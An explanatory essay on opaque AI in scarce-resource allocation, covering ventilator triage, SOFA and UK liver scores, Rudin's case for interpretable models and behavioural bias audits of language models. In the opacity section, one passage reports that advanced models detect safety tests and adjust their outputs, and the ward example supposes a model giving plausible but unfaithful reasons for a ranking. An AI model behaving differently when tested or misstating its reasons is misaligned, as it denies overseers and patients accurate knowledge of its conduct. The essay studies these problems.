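# The black-box problem and trust in AI allocation decisions

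## Allocation decisions and the reasons people ask for

An allocation decision divides something scarce among claimants, so that giving it to one denies it to another. Hospitals make such decisions when ventilators run short, transplant services when a donated organ becomes available, and housing authorities when a flat comes free. The decision subject is the person whose claim the decision grants or refuses.

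Software has helped with these decisions for decades, often through a points score that a clerk could work out by hand. The general language models behind today's chat assistants can read a whole medical record and return a ranking, but nobody can yet reliably trace how they arrive at it. Legge (2026), introducing research at Stanford's business school, calls this the black box problem: people see what goes into a model and what comes out, but what happens in between is a mystery. One of Legge's examples is assigning hospital beds. Legge notes that even a reasonable choice may seem biased or wrong to people if it isn't explained. In allocation, a system is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs, but those who need to follow how it gets from one to the other cannot. This can result from secrecy as well as complexity.

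### Prediction and value judgement

An allocation decision combines a prediction, such as who would survive with treatment, with a value judgement about whose claim counts for more. An imagined case helps separate the two. Five patients in a hospital ward have failing lungs, and the ward has two free ventilators. A clinician gives the five records to a general language model, which ranks the patients and writes two sentences of reasons. Suppose that the figures below are true, though nobody in the ward knows them.

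| Patient | Age | Order of arrival | Chance of survival with a ventilator | Chance without one | Years of life expected after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 2nd | 60% | 30% | 45 |
| B | 71 | 4th | 75% | 15% | 12 |
| C | 52 | 5th | 55% | 5% | 28 |
| D (kidney disease) | 46 | 1st | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| E | 19 | 3rd | 35% | 5% | 60 |

Each patient's gain from a ventilator is their chance of survival with it minus their chance without it. B gains 60 percentage points, C gains 50, D gains 40, and A and E gain 30 each. If the aim is to save the most lives, the ventilators go to B and C, and on average 1.75 of the five patients survive. If the aim is to save the most years of life, the ward multiplies each gain by the number of years the patient is expected to live after surviving. The results are 18 years for E, 14 for C, 13.5 for A, 8 for D and 7.2 for B, so the ventilators go to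 E and C, and the average number of survivors drops to 1.45. B moves from first place to last even though the predictions are the same. First come, first served would give the ventilators to D and A, with an average of 1.35 survivors. A lottery would give each patient a two-in-five chance of getting a ventilator.

The hospital can check the model's predictions against what happens to patients. If the model gives a 75% chance of survival to a hundred patients like B, and about 75 of them live, it predicted well. Checking is harder when the prediction is about how much a ventilator helps, because the hospital sees each patient's outcome only with a ventilator or only without one. A patient who lived with one might have lived without it, so researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing groups.

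No outcome can show whether the value judgement was right. The ward may learn next week that C lived, but that would not show that C's claim deserved to outrank B's. A hospital can still compare the model's ranking with a written policy or with the choices of a panel of doctors, and it probably should. But this only measures agreement with people who made the value judgement themselves, and other reasonable people would have made a different one.

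Value judgements also get into models whose makers set out only to predict. Leavitt (2025), in *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies*, tried to predict which census tracts would contain people who needed rescue after a hurricane. Leavitt, a US Coast Guard officer, used requests for help that a volunteer boat group, the Cajun Navy, received during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Of 1,165 tracts, 513 had at least one request. The best of twelve kinds of model was right about 65% of the time on tracts not used to train it. A model that predicted "no rescue" everywhere would have been right about 55% of the time, but Leavitt rejected it as a baseline because following it would mean searching nowhere. In choosing among the models, Leavitt gave particular weight to avoiding false negatives, which are tracts wrongly marked as needing no help. A person has to decide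 how much worse it is to miss a stranded family than to send a boat unnecessarily. The data also record who asked for help, which is not quite the same as who needed it.

### What each party wants to know

Suppose the model in the ward ranks the patients E, C, A, D, B. Its two sentences read: "Patients E and C have the best prospects of benefiting from ventilation. Patient B's age makes a good outcome unlikely."

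B's daughter, speaking for the patient, asks only about the decision in B's case. She wants to know why B came last, whether a different fact would have moved B up the list, and whether the record contained a mistake.

The clinician has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the ranking or overrule it. She needs to know whether the model is right about these five people, and whether it has missed something she can see from the bedside. She doesn't have the true figures. If she did, she would notice that B is the most likely of the five to survive with a ventilator, and that the model's second sentence is wrong.

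An auditor working for the hospital or a regulator wants to know whether the model treats patients with the same prospects alike, whatever their sex, race or address, and whether it follows the hospital's policy. The auditor can learn this only from patterns across thousands of such rankings, so even a perfect explanation of B's case would barely help.

The public, which includes every future patient, wants to know what rule the model applies, who chose it, and whether people would accept it. The model ranks patients in the same order as a ranking by years of life would. If the hospital's policy was to save the most lives, a different value judgement may have replaced that policy while being presented as a medical forecast. The match only suggests this, because something else could have produced the same order.

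An answer that satisfies one party can be useless to another. The daughter learns something from "At 50, B would have come second", but it doesn't help the clinician judge whether the ranking is right. An audit of ten thousand rankings may find no problems even though a clerk mistyped B's oxygen level. Publishing the rule informs the public but doesn't show that the model follows it. And the clinician could have excellent evidence that the predictions are accurate while the public objects to how the hospital uses them.

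### Terms for models and explanations

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an output. A feature is one input fact, such as age or blood oxygen. The weights are the numbers that determine how much each quantity counts, and training sets them by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large body of examples. A small risk score might look like this:

risk = 2 × (age over 65) + 3 × (low blood oxygen) + 1 × (kidney disease)

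Each bracket is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if not, and the weights are 2, 3 and 1. A patient over 65 with low blood oxygen and healthy kidneys scores 5. This model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output.

A neural network strings together a great many sums of this sort in layers, with a further mathematical step between layers so that the whole is more than one big sum. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point while processing an input. The weights stay fixed from patient to patient, while the activations change with each record. Large networks have billions of weights, and a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. (Researchers who study activations also use "feature" for a pattern in them that corresponds to a concept, such as old age.)

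A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Many current language models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision that the model or a separate method produces afterwards. The two sentences in the ward example are a post hoc explanation because they came after the ranking. A counterfactual is the same case with one or more facts changed, which lets someone ask whether the decision would change too. The clinician could resubmit B's record, changing only the age, from 71 to 51. If B rises to second place, age affected the ranking, whatever reasons the model gave.

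Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds. The sentence about B's age is plausible because older patients often do fare worse on ventilators, but it would be unfaithful if the model had put B last because the notes mention a care home. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model.

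### AI in disaster response and aid in late 2026

The ward example goes beyond what disaster agencies have documented. Their systems mostly rank places, showing which buildings have fallen, which roads are open and which districts to search first. These are still allocation decisions, because a crew sent to one street is unavailable to another. The head of Disha, a UN-backed data project that uses AI to map building damage from satellite images, made much the same point to AFP in Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026).

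Damage maps are the most developed use. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a Texas A&M University model that grades damage to buildings in drone photographs. After hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in 2024, it assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. People inspected every output before it reached the emergency managers, who decided what to do with it. The agencies in charge chose where the drones flew, and according to *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) they did so for their own purposes, not to suit the model. Texas A&M (2026) reported that 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on the tool by November 2026. Now named CLARKE, it produces maps and spreadsheets to help responders prioritise.

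Two severe earthquakes hit Venezuela on 24 June 2026. Within hours, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) started a rapid assessment that combined satellite images and AI damage detection with engineering models. UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026) reports that the results went directly into recovery plans and helped set priorities among municipalities and direct engineering teams. The government's public works authorities lead those plans, with UNDP assisting.

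Volunteer mappers worked on the same disaster at a finer scale. *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a data release from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), covers 157,252 buildings in Caracas alone, and the AI marked 246 of them as destroyed. HOTOSM treats results for single buildings as advisory and neighbourhood totals as more reliable. Volunteers then compare the AI's findings with the images. In HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas*, an area counts as confirmed damage only if more than half of the volunteers agree. By 2 July they had finished one area, La Guaira. Much of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings, where a satellite looking straight down could not detect it, so HOTOSM offers the Caracas map only as a screening aid for human reviewers.

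A research model for search and rescue comes closer to ranking people. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) describes the model, from work with Leavitt as first author. It predicts which census tracts will need the most rescues in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane, combining census data on who would struggle to leave with flood insurance data on where water is likely to rise. The Coast Guard or other responders would decide where to go and would eventually search every area, so the ranking would affect where they spend the early hours.

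Aid organisations also use AI to answer questions from displaced people. One trial of this use, though it did not involve allocation, shows how an agency decides that a system is not ready. Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, describes six months of testing by the International Rescue Committee in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored an AI assistant's answers for safety and for sensitivity to the client and to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly a quarter of answers still failed, the organisation had a person review every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. Annan is cautious because people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors, and this reason applies even more strongly to allocation.

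### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is a willingness to depend on something whose mistakes could cause harm. Reliance means acting on a system's output, with or without trust. For example, a clinician with only ten minutes for five patients may rely on a ranking she distrusts. Trust is warranted when evidence of how the system behaves in the kind of case at hand justifies relying on it.

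That condition is easy to miss. The Texas A&M researchers tested their model on 4,092 buildings from four disasters not used in its training. It got a macro F1 score of 0.554, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.175. This measure rewards a model for finding the true cases in each damage grade without raising false alarms. Manzini and colleagues found that the sharpness of drone images varied widely in the field, which hurt performance. Map data that did not line up with the images cut performance by at least 39.1% until people made corrections by hand. So although the test score was sound evidence about the test conditions, it was rather weak evidence of how well the model would perform on a particular flight over Florida.

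The tool's intended users seemed not to dwell on this. Manzini and colleagues trained 91 practitioners and were surprised that the group asked only one question about how well the model performed. Most wanted to know whether the outputs would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

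UNDP says credible numbers "create trust" early in a disaster, and it credits some of that trust to its openness about the limits of its estimates. Those caveats mattered because its first estimate of earthquake rubble, 1.2 million tonnes, rose to 2.1 million by mid-July after sharper images and field checks. It was reasonable to use the first figure to decide where to send inspectors, but anyone who had used it to order trucks would have planned for little more than half the rubble.

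People are also more likely to check for some of a system's errors than others. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) covers a related model that labelled roads after the same two hurricanes. Responders immediately inspected the roads it marked as damaged and largely ignored the labels for clear ones. A blocked road labelled "clear" therefore probably went unchecked, so responders could tolerate false alarms far better than misses. The clinician in the ward could easily do the same, examining E and C closely before she connects the ventilators but never going back to B's record.

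## Secrecy, complexity and published formulas

Neither the clinician in the ward nor B's daughter can follow how the model got from five records to a ranking, though perhaps for different reasons. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between large-scale computation and human reasoning. She argued that people need to know which kind they face before choosing a remedy.

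### Three kinds of opacity and their remedies

Secrecy means that a company or public body refuses to show how its system works. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or to an auditor who agrees to keep the details confidential. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats secrecy as the simplest form of opacity and the response to it as straightforward. But *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that secrecy can be hard to overcome and that people do not always want to. One common defence of secrecy is that claimants would game a score if they could see how it worked. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever raises a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. This reply works well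 enough for blood tests, but less well for facts that claimants report themselves, such as where a housing applicant slept last night.

Even when a system is open, a reader may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. A formula that is clear to a statistician may mean nothing to B's daughter. Training, a plain explanation or an expert working on the reader's behalf all help. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) points out that governments and judges can call on such experts.

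What *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch" is harder to deal with than secrecy, because even experts cannot put the system's calculation into terms that a person could reason with. Disclosure would only give the reader billions of weights. The choices are to use a simpler model or to find indirect ways of explaining and testing the complex one.

A system can have one kind of opacity without the others. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin observes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its maker published it. Anyone can download the weights of some language models, but this does much less to make them interpretable.

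### SOFA: a score anyone can add up

None of these kinds of opacity affects the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six signs of organ failure: lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood platelets and consciousness. A nurse can add up the points at the bedside to get a total from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient.

US states have plans, called crisis standards of care, for emergencies that overwhelm their hospitals. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, report that these plans prioritise the patients most likely to survive, rather than those who arrive first, and use SOFA to compare them. The plans sort the scores into tiers, with different cut-offs. A patient with 3 points for kidneys, 2 for lungs and 1 for circulation would score 6. On SOFA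 alone, that patient would miss the top tier in a system from Pennsylvania but reach it in systems from New York and Maryland. Anyone can check how the score was added up, but someone still had to choose the cut-offs.

SOFA is also a fairly weak guide to who will die. Li, Mao and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (2025), cite evidence that it predicts death only moderately well in ventilated patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports that age alone was a better predictor in hospital patients with COVID-19. Many crisis guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign of poor prospects, yet only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died. SOFA predicted death better than age in a general intensive care group, so the problem may be applying an old score to a new disease.

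Miller and colleagues tested whether the score means the same thing for Black and white patients. They used records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals, mostly from 2014 and 2015. The last column below shows the share of Black patients' stays that would wrongly lose top priority in a shortage so severe that only the top tier gets treatment.

| Origin of the tier system | SOFA scores in top tier | White patients in top tier who died | Black patients in top tier who died | Black patients' stays wrongly ranked too low |
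|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

To get the last column, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients until both groups in the top tier had the same risk of death, after adjusting for differences between hospitals. The cut-off rose by about two points. The bias would have been easy to miss because both groups had a median score of 4 and nearly equal shares reached the top tier. A comparison of only those shares in an earlier report had shown no disparity.

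The kidney points seem to be part of the cause. Among patients with equal kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of dying. These points depend on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher average levels than white patients with the same kidney function. The platelet points had the opposite error. The study can't establish the cause, and its patients fell ill before the COVID-19 pandemic. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that Black patients with COVID-19 also had higher scores, without a significant difference in deaths.

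Nobody could have found this fault just by reading the formula, which doesn't mention race. Researchers needed to know who had survived. Because the formula was public, they could then test each of its six parts separately.

The evidence for crisis triage rules in general is thin. Nates, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Society of Critical Care Medicine Guidelines*, set out to replace expert opinion with evidence on who should get intensive care in a crisis-level shortage. Their 21-member panel reviewed the research on five questions. It made one conditional recommendation and issued five statements of "no recommendation", because it found plenty of opinion but little evidence for the situations it considered. A hospital can therefore have a rule that everyone understands without knowing whether it saves more lives than another rule would.

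### The UK liver score: a formula that takes training to read

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is also public, but few people could work it out by hand. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ allocation in the UK, has used it since March 2018 to offer livers to most adults on the waiting list. It applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. If the donor was instead declared dead after their heart stopped, the liver goes to a transplant centre, which picks the recipient. Those livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

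*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 28 inputs to the score, 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 22, 16 about the patient and 6 about the donor or the match. They include age, type of liver disease, blood test results and the donor's cause of death.

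The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer:

benefit = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both figures cover the next five years only. They come from two Cox models, a standard statistical tool for survival. A Cox model starts from the survival curve of a typical patient and adjusts it for the patient in question:

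S(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S₀(t) is the share of typical patients still alive at time t. The x's measure how far this patient's inputs differ from the typical ones, and the b's are weights that statisticians estimated from past patients. The result, r, is the patient's risk of dying at any moment divided by the typical patient's. If 80% of typical patients survive a year, then 0.8², or 64%, of patients with r = 2 do. The area under the survival curve over five years gives the expected days alive in that period. NHSBT works this out for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available, and the patient with the largest benefit gets the first offer.

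People chose this objective openly. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. In NHSBT's presentation to transplant staff, the group's options included "need", which favours the patient who would die soonest without a liver, and "utility", which favours the one who would live longest with it. Benefit combines the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, benefit reduced waiting-list deaths and gave the most years of life.

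Anyone can look up the weights, but they are easy to misread. The methods paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) includes the weights then in use. In its model of survival without a transplant, the figure for hepatitis B is 23.66. A lay reader would conclude that these patients were 24 times as likely to die as the comparison group, people with alcoholic liver disease. But a second figure reduces the effect for patients with more bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails. At the average patient's bilirubin level, the two figures nearly cancel out, leaving a risk about 1.05 times that of the comparison group. This is Burrell's second kind of opacity, which a statistician can quickly clear up.

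After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates evened out across age groups, and fewer patients died soon after joining the list. Modelling with the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit shows why age matters so much. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker, on standard measures, than those aged 25 to 49, yet the formula gave the older group a median benefit of 1,317 days and the younger group 706. It predicted that both groups would live about 1,600 days with a transplant, but that without one older patients would live 263 days and younger patients 861.

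The liver score counts time alive only up to five years (1,826 days), so it cannot credit a 30-year-old with the decades a new liver might bring. In the ward, a ranking by years of life put the 19-year-old first, but the score's five-year limit removes most of a young patient's advantage. The prediction that younger patients can wait is also uncertain. Few people are still on the list after two years, and NHSBT's statisticians had so little data beyond that point that they recommended a simulated survival curve.

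The early fall in deaths has not held consistently. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, depending on the year. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

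NHSBT has corrected the scheme several times. In September 2019 an update to kidney and pancreas offers inadvertently introduced an untested change that altered which patients appeared on the list for a liver. NHSBT removed it after eight days. Its monitoring committee also worried that patients with liver cancer were getting few offers, and in October 2022 NHSBT introduced new weights based on more recent patients. In May 2023 it set the new weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer. The methods paper suggests a likely reason. Its new estimates put inpatients' risk of dying on the list at about half that of similar patients at home, which would have made inpatients, who looked sicker, seem less in need of a liver.

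Publishing the formula didn't prevent any of these problems, but it gave critics something specific to object to and let outsiders run the formula on their own patients to see whom it favoured.

### A general language model: no fixed inputs and no stated objective

The language model in the ward has no equivalent of the six organ systems or the 22 inputs. It takes in every word of the record, so the ranking could be affected by a mention of a care home, a doctor's sympathetic tone or the order in which the clinician pasted in the five records. An auditor can't list everything the model might have used, so it is hard to check that the model ignored what it should have.

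Nobody chose an objective for the language model's rankings either. The clinician can type "save the most lives" into the request, but this doesn't determine what the model calculates in the way that NHSBT's subtraction determines what the liver formula calculates. People who think the formula's five-year limit is unfair to the young can point to it, but if the language model treated age in a similar way, they would have no written rule to point to.

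All of Burrell's kinds of opacity can affect such a model at once. Its maker may keep the weights secret, the clinician may not know how neural networks work, and engineers with full access still can't follow the calculation. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in practice, because of their size, and in principle, because they form their own patterns from the data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds a problem outside Burrell's scheme. The most advanced models can detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs, so inspectors may not see how a model behaves in ordinary use.

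### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should usually refuse to use black boxes for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain them. Rudin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No separate explanation of a black box can be completely faithful to it.
2. When the stakes are high, an explanation that is sometimes wrong is not good enough.
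3. Black boxes also lead to mistakes in use, even when their predictions are accurate.
4. For most high-stakes problems, an interpretable model exists that is about as accurate.
5. So nobody should deploy a black box for such a decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The argument for the first premise is that an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must go wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. It can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except to the extent that race is correlated with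 age and criminal history.

This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the whole model, but weaker against a narrower test. If the clinician changes B's age and reruns the ranking, she learns something true about how the model responds to that record, even though she doesn't learn how the model works.

COMPAS also illustrates the mistakes people can make when using such a model. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, but a judge who can't see the formula may not realise this. The clinician who sees that B is breathing more easily has a similar problem, because she can't tell whether the model has already taken this into account. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

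The claim about accuracy is the most important, because without it the argument would ask hospitals to let some patients die for the sake of clarity. Rudin's best-known evidence is a model with three rules for predicting arrest within two years:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
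- in all other cases, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS. A computer found the rules by searching for the list that minimised

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the program that found these rules took less than a minute. Rudin had seen a similar result in a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, where different methods were within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved accuracy much more than a more complex method would have.

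In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes a legal requirement that an organisation wanting to use a black box show that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin also offers a weaker version, which would only require the organisation to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. The weaker version seems easy to defend, because a hospital would spend some analysts' time and learn what, if anything, it gained from the black box.

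### The Rashomon set

Rudin's examples don't show that simple models will do well in general. For that, Rudin relies on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is the set of all models that fit the same data about equally well:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy that the user will accept. Suppose the best model misjudges 200 of a hospital's 1,000 past patients, and the hospital would accept up to 210 mistakes. Every model that makes 210 or fewer is in the set. One might rely on age and blood oxygen, and another on kidney function and consciousness.

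If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noise, or random variation in outcomes, tends to make the set large. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so a complicated model that fits past patients closely has partly fitted this noise and does worse on new patients. Analysts respond by using only simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Similarly, if a wiggly curve fits widely scattered points well, a smoother curve close to it will fit nearly as well. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that proofs now support this under very general conditions.

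The argument holds only if the data are noisy enough and simple models can approximate the complicated ones. A good simple model is then likely to exist, but someone still has to find and test it.

The Rashomon set is more troubling in allocation because two models can each make 200 mistakes, but about different patients. A hospital that picks one model over the other is then deciding who gets a ventilator, and it can't justify that choice by accuracy. The two models may also differ in which facts matter most to their predictions. Rudin sees this as an opportunity, since the hospital can choose the fairest or most readable model in the set while losing little accuracy. For example, it could look for a replacement for SOFA that predicts equally well for Black and white patients. But a patient who loses out under the chosen model might reasonably ask why the hospital didn't use another.

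### Free text, and a design that divides the work

The main objection to Rudin is that short rules can't use written notes, which contain much of what a doctor knows about a patient. A points score has no place for "walks two miles a day" or "stopped dialysis in March". Rudin accepts part of this. According to the 2025 paper, enormously complex networks dominate language and image recognition because those tasks have little noise. For example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin's claim is about noisy problems, such as predicting who will survive.

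Li and colleagues offer a different challenge with a neural network they trained on hospital records to allocate ventilators day by day. In simulations, it led to fewer excess deaths and smaller racial differences than protocols based on severity or other illnesses. One advantage was that it compared patients with each other and took account of how many ventilators were left, whereas a SOFA score stays the same however bad the shortage is. But the main simulation assumed that everyone who needed a ventilator and didn't get one would die, when in practice some would survive. And given SOFA's weaknesses, beating the existing protocols is a fairly weak test. The result would count against Rudin only if the network also beat the best short rule that analysts could fit to the same records.

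One reply to the objection about free text is to have a language model extract a fixed list of facts from the notes and a published rule make the decision from those facts. Rudin's distinction supports this division. Language models do well at questions that usually have a definite answer, such as whether a note records kidney disease. Predicting whether the patient will survive is a noisy problem, so a simple rule may do about as well as anything else. The power-grid project worked in a similar way without a language model. The team turned data such as barely readable repair tickets into meaningful inputs for simple models, which were the most accurate they found.

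For the ward, the hospital might adopt the earlier small risk score, which depends on age, blood oxygen and kidney disease. The language model would answer three yes-or-no questions about each patient and quote the passage that supports each answer. The clinician would check the quotes against the record, and anyone could then add up the points. B's daughter could see which facts counted against B and challenge a wrong one, although the hospital could still send her a letter that misstated the reason. The public could argue about the weights. The language model would remain a black box, but people could check each answer without knowing how the model reached it.

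The design has its own weak points. Extraction errors add up, as typing errors do. If the model gets 1% of facts wrong, about 3% of records will contain an error when the rule has three inputs, and about 20% when it has 22. The passages the model copies out can show that a fact is present, but not that the model missed another, so someone also has to read a sample of full records. The rule itself may also be poor, as SOFA shows.

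The choice of questions matters most. The model has no discretion over whether a patient is over 65, but it has a great deal over whether the patient is frail, and a care home or a sympathetic doctor could influence that judgment just as they might have influenced the original ranking. For the published rule to determine the decision, a hospital has to ask only about facts that two careful readers of the same notes would agree on, even though this leaves out some of what an experienced doctor would notice.

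## What testing a model from outside can establish

A hospital might decide that a short published rule leaves out too much, and let a language model rank the patients instead. It could still test the model with a behavioural audit, which examines a model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside it. The auditor only needs to be able to submit cases, so an audit is possible even if the model is secret and has billions of weights.

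### The steps of an audit

The auditor chooses cases, which can be past records, invented patients or a mixture. For each case, the auditor makes a counterfactual by changing one fact, such as the patient's sex, and submits both versions to the model. If the model's decisions differ, the pair has flipped.

flip rate = pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs

A flip does not yet show that the changed fact mattered. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same record can lead to different decisions on different tries. The auditor therefore has to submit identical cases repeatedly as well. Suppose the model in the ward gives B a ventilator on 80% of tries with nothing changed. The chance that two tries disagree is then

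0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

If the auditor changes B's age and 35% of pairs flip, age has made little difference. That result would fit a fall in B's chance of a ventilator from 80% to 75%.

The direction of the flips is often more useful than their number. Noise should cause about as many flips in each direction, so if most flips go against women, noise is an unlikely explanation.

### Separating bias from noise

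Young and Matthews (*EQUITRIAGE*, 2026) ran an audit of this kind on emergency triage, which sorts arriving patients from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent). They used records from a Boston hospital to write short cases that listed each patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medications, and added invented first names. For 9,346 cases, they made a second version with the patient's gender switched and the name changed to match. Five models from five companies rated both versions, on a setting meant to make their answers repeatable.

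| Model | Pairs that flipped when gender and name changed | Flips rating the woman less urgent, for each flip rating the man less urgent | Pairs that flipped with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

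Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat a flip rate below 5% as noise, and all five models exceeded it. They also submitted 500 unchanged cases twice to Gemini, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed. But the last column suggests that some of the other models are much noisier. Removing the name, age and gender from both versions of a case should leave two identical texts. Young and Matthews tried this as a remedy for bias, but it also tests for noise. DeepSeek changed its rating about as often with these texts as it did with swapped genders, and Nemotron changed its rating more often than it did with swapped genders. The test isn't exact, because a case may be harder to rate without the patient's age. Still, Nemotron's flip rate alone would make it look like the most biased of the five, when most of its flips may have nothing to do with gender.

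The direction of the flips is better evidence than their rate. In these flips, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the texts no longer mentioned name, age or gender. It was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 flips and the man in 10. So gender affected DeepSeek's ratings, even though its flip rate was no higher than its apparent noise.

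A check against outcomes would probably have missed this imbalance. At every urgency level that DeepSeek assigned, the hospital had admitted nearly equal shares of women and men, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. The imbalance amounted to only about 4% of all pairs, which is easy to miss in group averages.

Everything apart from the chosen fact has to stay the same, which can be hard. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender in the cases they gave Gemini, 19.2% of ratings flipped, more than when they changed the name too. They suggest that a name that matches the gender makes the model's ratings steadier. But they ran the two tests through different computing services, which could account for some of the flips.

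The order of the records can also affect a ranking. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on real records from the US transplant system, using 20 donated kidneys with 15 medically compatible candidates each. Each list was shuffled three times and each order repeated five times, for 300 trials per task. When the models ranked all 15 candidates, a typical candidate's position varied from trial to trial by about three places with GPT-4o and about one with Gemini 2.0 Pro. GPT-4o might rank a candidate third in one trial and sixth in the next, with nothing changed except perhaps the order of the list.

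### Consistency and correctness

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to get all 16 answers right across four tries at each of the four variants.

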